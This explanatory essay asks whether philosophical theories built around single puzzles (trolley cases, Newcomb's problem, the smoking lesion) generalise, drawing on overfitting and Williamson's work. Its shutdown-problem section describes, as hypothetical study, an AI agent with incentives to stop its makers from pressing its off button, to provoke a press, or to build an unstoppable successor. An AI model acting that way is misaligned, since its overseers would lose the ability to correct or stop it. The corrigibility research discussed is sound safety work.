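# Theories built to solve one thought experiment, and whether they hold beyond it

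## Which puzzles are at issue, and how does a theory get built on one?

A thought experiment is an imagined case that philosophers use to test or motivate a theory. It describes a person's situation, their options and what would follow from each, and leaves open what they should do. A reader's answer is a verdict, meaning a judgement about what is right or rational in the case. A theory is a general rule that gives verdicts for a range of cases, including ones its author never thought of.

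Some theories are built largely around a single case. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, split into rival schools largely over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money. Those schools have long tested each other's theories on a second puzzle, the smoking lesion. Moral philosophers have argued about runaway trolleys for more than fifty years, and researchers who want AI systems to stay under human control study the shutdown problem, which concerns a machine and its off switch. Nobody expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, but decision theorists hope that whatever settles that case will also hold for ordinary choices about money, health or work. It may not, because a theory can fit the cases it was built on, including their errors, so closely that it does worse on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting.

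### The trolley cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot published the first trolley case in 1967, in a paper on abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working onto one where a single man is working. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people would steer the tram and would be appalled at framing the man. As Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, philosophers usually use the term "trolley problem" for this contrast between cases, rather than for a single story about a trolley and a lever.

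Two later cases have become the standard pair, and Greene states them side by side in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five people, but you are standing next to a large man on a bridge over the track. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley, and he will die. In both cases, the outcomes are certain, there is no third option, and you know nothing about the people that would make one life count for more than another. Most people say you may divert the trolley but may not push the man.

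Philosophers usually work on such a pair in a cycle. They collect verdicts, look for a principle that would explain them, search for a new case where the principle gives an answer they cannot believe, and then revise the principle. Thomson (1985) goes through this cycle twice in a few pages of *The Trolley Problem*.

Thomson starts with Foot's driver and with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. Everybody Thomson asked agreed that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. Thomson reconstructs Foot's explanation of both verdicts as two claims, that killing one is worse than letting five die and that killing five is worse than killing one. The surgeon's choice is between killing one and letting five die, so he may not operate. The driver will kill somebody either way, so he may kill the smaller number.

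Thomson then changes the case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing at the switch, a version now known as Switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills no one, so Foot's principle forbids turning the trolley. Thomson judges that the bystander may turn it, and gives up the principle. A possible replacement depends on whether the one person is needed to save the five. The surgeon could have saved no one if the healthy visitor had vanished just before the operation, so the surgeon uses him. The bystander could save the five even if the man on the side track were not there. But in a further case, Loop, the side track curves back to the main one, and only the body of the heavy man on it keeps the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs him, yet Thomson cannot believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, so this principle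 is also too simple.

At each stage, theorists could instead have kept the principle and dropped the verdict. Thomson eventually did so when, as Lillehammer notes, she came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley. On her later view, anyone who had shaped a principle to fit her 1985 verdict had relied on a mistaken judgment.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented this puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

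| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The details of Newcomb's problem matter more than they seem to, and Neal (2026) lists them in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor fills the boxes before you start to deliberate, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The predictor cannot see the future. You play once and care only about the money. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two, and nothing you know about yourself gives you reason to think it more or less accurate in your own case. Neal shows why the last condition is needed with other philosophers' example of a game show. The contestant is a philosophy graduate student, the predictor has asked her only whether she is one, and she knows that such students nearly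 always take both boxes. She can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so her problem differs from the original and is easy to solve by taking both boxes.

Applying a theory to the puzzle takes a little vocabulary. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it; here one dollar can count as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Where the act A might meet the states of the world S1, S2 and so on,

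EU(A) = P(S1) × u(A, S1) + P(S2) × u(A, S2) + …

One option dominates another if it does better in every state. Choosing the dominant option can be a mistake when the choice changes how likely each state is. Suppose a student will either pass an exam or fail it. Not studying dominates studying, because the student has more fun without studying whether they pass or fail. But studying raises the chance of passing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on the example. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without, and the chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

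So the probabilities in the formula have to depend somehow on the act, and there are two accounts of how. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It uses the probability of each state given that one performs the act:

V(A) = P(S1 | A) × u(A, S1) + P(S2 | A) × u(A, S2) + …

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal results. Of its several versions, the simplest to write down is David Lewis's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out:

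U(A) = P(K1) × u(A, K1) + P(K2) × u(A, K2) + …

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. For the student, one such hypothesis is "I will pass only if I study". The probabilities of the K's stay the same whichever act is being evaluated, but the hypotheses already include the effect of studying, so CDT also recommends studying. The two theories agree like this in most ordinary choices, so those choices do little to decide between them, which is why an unusual case where they disagree is appealing.

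In Newcomb's problem they come far apart. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. EDT gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and taking one box wins easily. It would still win with a much worse predictor; Neal puts the threshold at an accuracy of 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. For CDT, let p be your probability, before you act, that the million is in the opaque box. Your choice has no causal influence on that, so p is the same on both lines:

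U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly 1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is and however good the predictor is. Dominance reasoning seems appropriate here because the choice, unlike studying, cannot change the state.

Both verdicts are compelling. People who take one box nearly always leave rich, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. But a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to have as much money as possible would hope you took both, whether the box was full or empty.

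### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s people learned that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies promoted the idea that some genetic trait causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The smoking lesion is a puzzle in which that idea is true. You would enjoy smoking, and you know that smoking does not cause cancer. You also know that a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. You cannot tell whether you have the lesion, and you can do nothing about it. Should you smoke?

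*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through a small model. Smoking adds 1 to your utility and cancer takes away 10. Your probability of cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you do not. EDT yields

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

so you should abstain. On CDT your probability of cancer is the same whichever you do, and smoking is better by 1. This time the verdict most people find natural goes with CDT. Giving up a pleasure in order to avoid evidence of a disease, while doing nothing to avoid the disease, looks pointless. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker who already feels the craving learns nothing more from lighting up (the "tickle defence"), and whether that reply works decides how much the case can prove.

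Versions of the puzzle differ on whether smoking itself causes cancer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws the puzzle as a diagram with arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and another from smoking to cancer, but notes that many formulations leave out this last effect. If smoking does contribute to cancer, CDT may advise against it too, so the puzzle cleanly divides the theories only in versions without that effect.

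Nozick used a case similar to the lesion against a simple defence of one-boxing. In a reply to readers' letters in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he imagined a man who may have inherited a fatal gene that also gives its carriers a scholarly bent. The man would rather be an academic, but he takes up professional baseball because that choice would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". But he also warned that whatever makes Newcomb's problem hard and the baseball case easy might be a reason to decide them differently, and that anyone who argues from the parallel has to show that it is not.

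CDT recommends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, while EDT recommends taking one box and abstaining. Someone who thinks it best to take one box and to smoke therefore needs a different theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) starts from those two judgments. It credits the lesion problem to Brian Skyrms and restates it with the sums from Newcomb's problem, valuing the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. It proposes functional decision theory (FDT), on which one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run.

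### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the fourth puzzle. An artificial agent has a button that its makers can press to turn it off. In the form that Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives it, the task is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
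3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses much the same three conditions. Each is easy to meet alone; a rock, for example, satisfies the second. Meeting all three at once is hard, and Thornley's basic setting shows why. In it, the agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely. Saying that the agent prefers one of these options need only mean that it would pick that one.

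Suppose, using invented numbers, that the makers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent interferes to prevent a press, and 0.9 if the agent provokes them. Finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 5, while preventing a press has 9. If shutdown is instead worth 20, to encourage the agent to cooperate, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 15 and provoking a press has 19. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants the button pressed may do something harmful just to get its makers to press it. Making shutdown and finishing the work equally valuable would remove both incentives in this toy case, and much of the later work examines how that fix performs in more complex cases.

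### Judgements and requirements

Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the trolley cases are verdict puzzles, in which a theory has to match or explain judgements about a case. The shutdown problem is a design puzzle, in which the task is to design an agent that meets listed requirements. Thornley calls it an engineering problem more than a philosophical one, and assigns it to "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build ones that do.

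The difference matters for transfer, meaning a theory's success on cases that played no part in building it. When a theory made for a verdict puzzle fails to transfer, the only result is a wrong verdict on another case, and its defenders can always answer that the verdict is right and our intuitions are wrong. Causal decision theorists answer this way when critics point out that one-boxers get rich. They say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A designer can't answer this way, because an agent that passes on paper and then disables its button in a situation the model left out has misbehaved, even if the theory behind it is elegant.

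Design puzzles have their own weakness, because their lists of requirements can omit something important. The original version by Soares and colleagues also required any new agents that the system builds to obey shutdown commands. Thornley's three requirements don't include this, so an agent could satisfy all three and still build a successor with no shutdown button. Soares and colleagues said they did not expect to attach literal buttons to real machines. They chose the problem as a small formal model of corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, so they hoped from the start that the work would apply beyond the puzzle.

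### How far people agree on the verdicts

A theory that has to match verdicts needs verdicts to match. In 2020 the PhilPapers survey put dozens of questions to professional philosophers, and 1,785 of them took part. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these shares of people who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Puzzle | Leading answer | Opposite answer | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
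| Newcomb's problem | two boxes, 39.0% | one box, 31.2% | 30.8% | 1,071 |
| Switch | switch, 63.4% | don't switch, 13.3% | 24.9% | 1,736 |
| Footbridge | don't push, 56.0% | push, 22.0% | 22.6% | 1,740 |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because people could endorse more than one answer. The philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem did not agree on a verdict, and another 714 skipped it or did not know the puzzle well enough to answer.

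Specialists are much less divided. Among 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. This might reflect expertise, or people who find two-boxing obvious might be more likely to stay in a field where most of their colleagues agree with them. The sample is also small. Readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1973 leaned the other way. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for one box and 37 for both, according to Gardner's column. A theorist who wants a theory to fit the verdict on Newcomb's problem therefore has to decide first whose verdict to use.

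The trolley figures look firmer, with a clear majority on each case, but the survey asked what one ought to do, whereas Thomson claimed in 1985 only that the bystander may turn the trolley. A philosopher who thinks it is permissible either to turn it or to leave it had no obvious answer to choose. The trolley problem also depends on holding two verdicts together, switch but don't push, and the separate totals don't show how many philosophers hold both. The share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a little over half.

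## Can a philosophical theory overfit?

Each of Thomson's principles fitted the trolley cases known at the time and then failed on the next one. Statisticians see a similar pattern when they fit curves to measurements, and in that setting they can calculate what goes wrong.

### A curve through every point

Suppose a quantity y always equals another quantity x. A scientist who does not know this measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gets 0, 1, 3 and 3. The third reading should have been 2. She wants a formula that will predict y at x = 4.

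A cubic equation has four coefficients, so she can always choose them to make the curve pass exactly through four points. Here that gives

y = −0.5x³ + 2x² − 0.5x

Or she could use the straight line that comes closest to the points, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared misses:

y = 0.1 + 1.1x

| x | Truth | Measured | Cubic | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
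| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 | not yet | −2 | 4.5 |

The cubic matches every measurement but misses the next value, at x = 4, by 6, because it bends to reach the bad reading at x = 2 and the bend carries on past the data. The line misses every measurement a little but is off by only 0.5 at x = 4. Because the line cannot bend, its largest miss, 0.7, is at the bad reading, which gives the scientist a reason to measure there again that she would not have if she fitted the cubic.

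More data will not help if she keeps adding a coefficient to fit each new point. Suppose she measures y at x = 4 and correctly gets 4. She adds a fifth coefficient so that the curve passes through all five points, and the new curve predicts 15 at x = 5. A straight line refitted to the same five points predicts 5.2.

The adjustable coefficients are the formula's degrees of freedom. The cubic has four and the line two. Fewer is not always better: the best flat line has only one, and it predicts 1.75 everywhere. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) proposed that philosophers of science balance fit against simplicity with a result of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the formula, in which k is the number of adjustable parameters:

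score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

A higher score means better expected accuracy on new data. Which curve scores higher on the four points depends on how noisy the measurements are. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the line wins with a score of −3.4 to the cubic's −4 (leaving out a constant that both share). If the standard deviation is 0.2, the line's score drops to −10.75 and the cubic wins easily. So the scientist cannot tell how much misfit to accept without some idea of how noisy her data are.

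Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, applied the idea to the old question of whether a theory gains more support from observations it predicted than from ones its author already had. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, which in effect serves as held-out cases. Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If they arrive at the same theory, or if anyone can work out and compare the Akaike scores of their theories, it makes no difference how each theory was built. But if nobody knows what the theories are or how the two women built them, Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit. Philosophers can read each other's theories but cannot compute a score for them, so they have to judge overfitting partly by how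 well a theory handles new cases.

Fitting a theory to known data is not a fault in itself. In an example from Deborah Mayo, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone computes a class's average test score from the students' scores. The claim about the average is built from those scores, and they could hardly support it better. Hitchcock and Sober hypothesize that such fitting is a problem only when the method has no guard against overfitting.

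### Verdicts as measurements

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Timothy Williamson (2024) argues that much recent philosophy has no guard against overfitting. He compares a verdict about whether a claim is true in an imagined case to a measurement. Verdicts are data in this sense, and some are false.

Many philosophers drop a theory as soon as they accept one counterexample to it. In the draft chapter *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), Williamson calls this practice "error-fragile", a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. People who permanently discard a theory at the first contrary report will eventually discard a true one. The risk grows with the number of cases. If 40 verdicts each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 were right would be about 13%, so a theory that matched them all would probably match at least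 one wrong verdict.

Philosophers have some protection against one person's slip, since a verdict rarely becomes standard unless most of the people working on the topic find it convincing. This does not help with an error that everyone makes. Williamson thinks that such errors come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful. One of his examples, in the chapter *Heuristics* (2023), is the rule that small changes don't matter. Mary is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. Asked where she was when she slapped him, people answer "London", although the step could have taken her over the city boundary. The rule is nearly always right, and we rely on it every day. But it also implies that losing one hair never makes a man bald, and if we apply it often enough we reach the conclusion that a man with no hair isn't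 bald.

Asking more people will not expose an error of this kind, because they all use the same rule. Williamson reports that experiments increasingly find lay people and philosophers giving much the same verdicts on most thought experiments. This suggests that philosophers' training does not distort their verdicts, but the shared verdicts could still be false. The large majority who would divert the trolley in the PhilPapers survey could also be wrong.

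Because we can't directly observe which verdicts are wrong, Williamson suggests looking for signs of overfitting. A theory behaves like a scientist's overfitted curve if it keeps gaining conditions as new cases arise but keeps failing on later ones.

### Defining knowledge

Williamson finds this symptom in philosophers' long effort to define knowledge. On one simple definition, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers agree that it is not knowledge.

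An obvious repair is to require that the belief does not rest on anything false. Smith's belief rests on the false belief about the Ford, so the new definition correctly implies that he lacks knowledge. But a driver might happen to look at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. His belief that he sees a barn rests on no falsehood, and many philosophers still deny that he knows it. The definition therefore needed a further condition, and then others. Defenders added requirements to exclude cases that weren't knowledge, and alternatives to include genuine cases that a definition had left out. Williamson points out that this process never produced a stable definition. The definitions also became hard to believe as accounts of an everyday word. Children use "know" fluently, but working out whether one of the later definitions applies to a case is more like interpreting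 a complicated statute.

One could go back to the simple definition and treat the Gettier verdict like the bad reading at x = 2. Brian Weatherson (2003) made a related suggestion, and Jonathan Weinberg (2017) took up the question of whether noise and curve-fitting give an argument for the simple definition. Williamson thinks the idea deserves a hearing, but he makes four demands on anyone who defends it. They must

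1. say which heuristic produces the mistaken verdict,
2. give independent evidence that people use this heuristic,
3. show how it leads them to deny knowledge in Gettier cases, and
4. explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief, instead of to some relation that is closer to the heuristic and absent from Gettier cases.

He knows of no promising attempt to meet any of the four demands. They are useful well beyond this debate, because without something like them anyone could save any theory by calling its counterexamples illusions. A utilitarian who says that one should push the man off the footbridge, and that our horror at it is a glitch, needs to answer at least the first three.

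Williamson also doubts that the simple definition was ever a good theory. We say that animals and small children know things, such as where the food is, but it seems out of place to ask whether they are justified. The definition also conflicts with the views of the philosophers most likely to want it, who think justification depends only on how things seem from the inside. If two people have the same experiences and the same true, justified belief, but only one has reliable eyesight, these philosophers would usually say that only that person has knowledge, even though both meet the definition.

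His last argument uses a formal model of belief instead of a verdict. When any truth is joined by "or" to something a person justifiably believes, the result is true because of the first half. It is also justified, assuming that someone justified in believing one half is justified in believing the whole. In such a model, the statements a person knows according to the definition are exactly those of this form, including Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona. Williamson admits that the assumption may be unrealistic, but he thinks a definition that groups things so oddly in a simple model is unlikely to do better in a complicated one.

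If Williamson is right, the Gettier literature is a slightly awkward example of overfitting. The scientist's cubic went wrong because of a false reading, but Williamson thinks the Gettier verdict is true. He also conjectures that no correct definition of the kind philosophers wanted exists, so they cannot have rejected one. The literature does show the symptom of overfitting, a series of ever longer theories that fail on new cases. That symptom can evidently appear without any bad data, when no theory of the kind people insist on is correct.

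### When an extra part is worth having

Adding to a theory sometimes improves it greatly. Williamson's example is the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". "2 + 2 = 4" and "Foot published the first trolley case in 1967" are both true, but putting "necessarily" in front keeps the first true and makes the second false. A theory that assigns sentences only truth or falsity cannot explain this difference. Between 1959 and 1963, Saul Kripke added a parameter, so that each sentence is true or false relative to a possible world, and "necessarily p" is true when p is true in every world. He then added a relation that determines which worlds count relative to a given world. This lets the theory also handle "possible" in the sense of "permitted", where something can happen without being permitted.

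Kripke's models added what a scientist would count as two new degrees of freedom, and they were a great success, taken up by linguists, computer scientists and economists. Williamson concludes that every added parameter has a drawback, but that there is no formula for when to stop adding them. In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he contrasts Kripke's advance with later attempts to draw finer distinctions of meaning than possible worlds allow, which are his book's main case study of overfitting. He says these attempts came mainly from apparent counterexamples and have found fewer uses outside metaphysics, whereas Kripke's advance came with a powerful general framework that soon found uses elsewhere.

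Kit Fine, who developed one of those later theories, disputes how Williamson counts degrees of freedom. On Fine's theory, the meaning of a sentence depends on which states of affairs make it true and which make it false. One version specifies the two separately, which Williamson counts as an extra degree of freedom. Williamson says that a student who has learned exactly what makes a sentence true should not need another lesson on what makes it false. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, Fine (2026) takes this worry seriously and answers it, for simple sentences, with a relation of exclusion between states. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green. Whatever excludes the states that make a sentence true will then make it false.

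Fine denies that exclusion is one more thing to adjust, because he takes it to be a constant, like the speed of light. Williamson's preferred theory also needs a constant, the set of all possible worlds. A different set would change which claims count as necessary, but nobody changes the set to accommodate an awkward case. Williamson replies that a constant can be fixed but unknown, so theorists can still choose among competing guesses about it to fit the cases. Physicists who explained every awkward result by adding another tiny curled-up dimension of space would be overfitting, even though the true number of dimensions is fixed. He also grants that overfitting comes in degrees and that Fine's theory is far from the extreme.

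Counting a theory's parts seems unlikely to settle a dispute like this one. Williamson concedes that even for curves the count is only a rough guide. A sine wave has three adjustable numbers, one fewer than a cubic, yet with a high enough frequency it can fit all sorts of data that aren't wave-like. It is probably more useful to ask whether a theory's defenders changed the part in question when a new case counted against the theory.

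Daniel Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, is more sympathetic to Williamson, and his example shows another drawback of flexibility, which is that a model that accommodates more facts about people can predict less about them. A standard model represents a person's beliefs by the set of possibilities they have not ruled out. Someone who hears that a fair die has landed on a prime number is left with 2, 3 and 5, each with probability 1/3, and the model then implies which bets they should accept. It cannot represent someone who is unsure whether 4 is prime, though such people exist. We could include them by doubling the six possibilities to twelve, so that each number appears once as prime and once as not prime. But then learning that the number was prime implies nothing about which number it was, and we have to specify separately how the person will bet.

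Greco calls Williamson a "bullet biter", someone who will accept a strange verdict to keep a simple theory, and contrasts such people with particularists, who trust their judgements about cases over any general principle. He regards the difference as a matter of degree. He also mentions the awkward fact that modern AI models have astronomical numbers of parameters and don't seem to overfit. Williamson replies, in Greco's summary, that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction, and that a model of that size doesn't provide it. That may be so, but the objection to overfitted curves was that they predict badly, which is a different complaint.

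### How far the comparison holds

The journal *Argumenta*, in its call for papers on the book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, lists as an open question how to make sense of overfitting, a statistical notion, in philosophy. There are several reasons to doubt that a philosophical theory can overfit.

Philosophers have few cases to work with, perhaps scores of standard ones in epistemology, and a debate in decision theory may depend on three or four. With so few, nobody can estimate how noisy the verdicts are, and in the calculation above, the choice between the line and the cubic depended on that noise. A philosopher who thinks verdicts are nearly always right will reasonably accept a more complicated theory than someone who thinks they are often wrong.

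The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because philosophers invent them as counterexamples to the latest theory instead of spreading them evenly, as the scientist did with her measurements. A theory could be right about every choice that people actually face and still fail most of the published examples. A failure on such a case is therefore less damning than a failed prediction about the next plant or planet, and a success is more impressive. We should also be less confident in the verdicts on these cases, since rules of thumb that evolved or developed around ordinary situations are most likely to go wrong in extraordinary ones.

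Philosophers also have no instrument for checking a verdict. The scientist who suspects her reading at x = 2 can measure again with a better gauge, but a philosopher who suspects a verdict can mostly consult only other verdicts, or theories that rest on them. A preference for simplicity also gives little protection against errors that run in one direction. If the scientist's gauge had doubled every value, she would have recorded 0, 2, 4 and 6. The line y = 2x fits those readings perfectly and would keep predicting the gauge's future readings. A shared heuristic might mislead philosophers in the same way, with a simple theory that describes the heuristic very well and the subject badly. So the two halves of Williamson's case fit together less neatly than they first appear to. A preference for simple theories helps to catch scattered errors, but exposing a shared error takes the sort of independent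 evidence that he asks for in his four demands.

A reader commenting on Leiter's *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), a blog post about Greco's review of the book, objected that in the study of meaning, a shared pattern of judgement is not an error. Mistakes in using language usually show up as departures from how competent speakers talk. When competent speakers consistently depart from a simple theory, their usage is what the theory is supposed to explain. The reader found this less obvious for metaphysics, where the judgements often come from people with a stake in the outcome. The objection has some force for words like "know", whose meaning presumably depends on how people use them, but less for Newcomb's problem, since most decision theorists would deny that popular agreement could make a choice rational.

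A fitted curve can be slightly off and still be useful, but many philosophical theories are universal claims. "All knowledge is justified true belief" is false if there is a single genuine exception, however well it does elsewhere. Someone who keeps such a theory despite a contrary verdict about a case has to say that the verdict is mistaken, and can't dismiss it as a small error. Williamson accepts that one proven counterexample is decisive in mathematics, and he recommends that philosophers build simplified models more often, which aren't meant to be exact. Few theories about Newcomb's problem or the trolley cases are offered as models of this kind.

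The comparison therefore can't establish how many conditions a theory may have or how many verdicts it may reject. Its most useful lesson is that when a theorist has adjusted a theory until it matches a case, the match is little evidence that the theory is true. The theory needs support from elsewhere.

### Four kinds of transfer

That other support can come from at least four places, and a theory may find it in one and not in the rest.

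A theorist can test a theory by changing some details of the thought experiment and checking whether the theory still gives a believable answer, as Thomson did when she bent the side track in the trolley problem into a loop. Variants are easy to produce, and a failure can show that the theory depends on an incidental detail. Success is weaker evidence, because the same heuristic probably produces our verdicts on both the original and the variant. If that heuristic is wrong about both, a theory that reproduces its error will still pass.

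**Unrelated puzzles** differ in both their story and the source of their difficulty. A single mistaken habit of thought is less likely to explain a theory's success on two very different puzzles. Critics of EDT gave it something like this test when they moved from Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor, to the smoking lesion, which doesn't. But it isn't always clear how different two puzzles are, as Nozick's caution about his baseball player showed.

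A theory may also gain support from arguments that don't rely on verdicts about cases, such as a proof from general principles or a formal model. Williamson's model of justified true belief is a negative example, since it counts against the definition without relying on anyone's judgment about whether Smith has knowledge in the Barcelona case. Such an argument is only as independent as its premises, and it adds little if someone chose them because they lead to the favoured verdict.

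People can test a theory by applying it to actual choices, institutions or machines. This is the most important test for the shutdown problem, but verdict puzzles are harder to test this way. We can observe how much money one-boxers make, or whether a trolley principle predicts what people do at a real switch, but a principle could predict that perfectly and still be wrong about what they ought to do.

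## Has a theory built on one puzzle gone on to work widely?

Expected utility began as an answer to the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin-tossing game. Economists now use it to study insurance, investment and many other risky choices, and CDT and EDT both build on it. It is probably the best example of a theory that came to be used well beyond its original puzzle, though the general rule of maximizing expected utility spread more widely than the logarithmic utility function Daniel Bernoulli used to solve the puzzle.

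### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli asked what the following game is worth. Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and then pays Paul. Paul gets 1 ducat if heads comes up on the first toss, 2 if it first comes up on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. (*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the standard modern version, in which every prize is twice as large.)

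Mathematicians of the time valued a gamble at its expected payoff, the average of the prizes weighted by their probabilities. Here that is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

which grows without limit. By this rule Paul should turn down any sum of money for his place in the game, yet Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell it for 20 ducats.

His cousin Daniel proposed a solution in a Latin paper of 1738, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Daniel Bernoulli argued that people should average the utility of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves, because a thousand ducats matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. He assumed that a small gain dx adds utility dy in inverse proportion to the wealth x that a person already has:

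dy = b × dx / x

With this assumption, utility is the logarithm of wealth, multiplied by the constant b. For someone who owns nothing else, the average logarithm of the prizes is

1/2 × log 1 + 1/4 × log 2 + 1/8 × log 4 + 1/16 × log 8 + … = log 2 × (0 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …)

The bracket adds up to 1, so the average is log 2, and the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to this person. It is worth about 3 ducats to someone who already has 10, about 4 to someone with 100, and about 6 to someone with 1,000. The constant b cancels out of these calculations, so Bernoulli had no number he could adjust to get sensible values.

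A faster-growing prize brings the paradox back. Suppose Peter pays 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each prize being the square of the one before. In base 2, the logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and their average is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The mathematician Karl Menger made this point in 1934. It applies to any utility that can grow without limit, since someone can always choose prizes large enough to make the expected utility infinite. A ceiling on utility prevents this, and Gabriel Cramer had suggested one in 1728, in a letter that Bernoulli quotes. If sums above about 17 million ducats give no extra pleasure, the original game is worth 13 ducats. Cramer doubted that this assumption was quite true, and also tried making utility the square root of money, which makes the game worth 2.9 ducats. But the square root has no ceiling, so faster-growing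 prizes make the game's value infinite again.

### Which part of the solution lasted

Bernoulli applied his rule to trade in the same paper. A merchant in St Petersburg is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so his average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. He should never buy it if he judges by expected payoff. Under Bernoulli's rule, he should buy it if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and anyone who owns more than about 14,243 rubles should sell it to him. The rule therefore explains how both sides can gain from insurance.

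Bernoulli's logarithmic utility also explains why traders spread their goods over several ships. His second trader has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them on one ship and 7,033 if he divides them between two, although the expected payoff is 7,200 either way. Insurance and split cargoes weren't strictly new tests of the theory, because Bernoulli already knew that merchants used both. But he had not shaped the logarithm to fit them, and they have little in common with an endless coin game.

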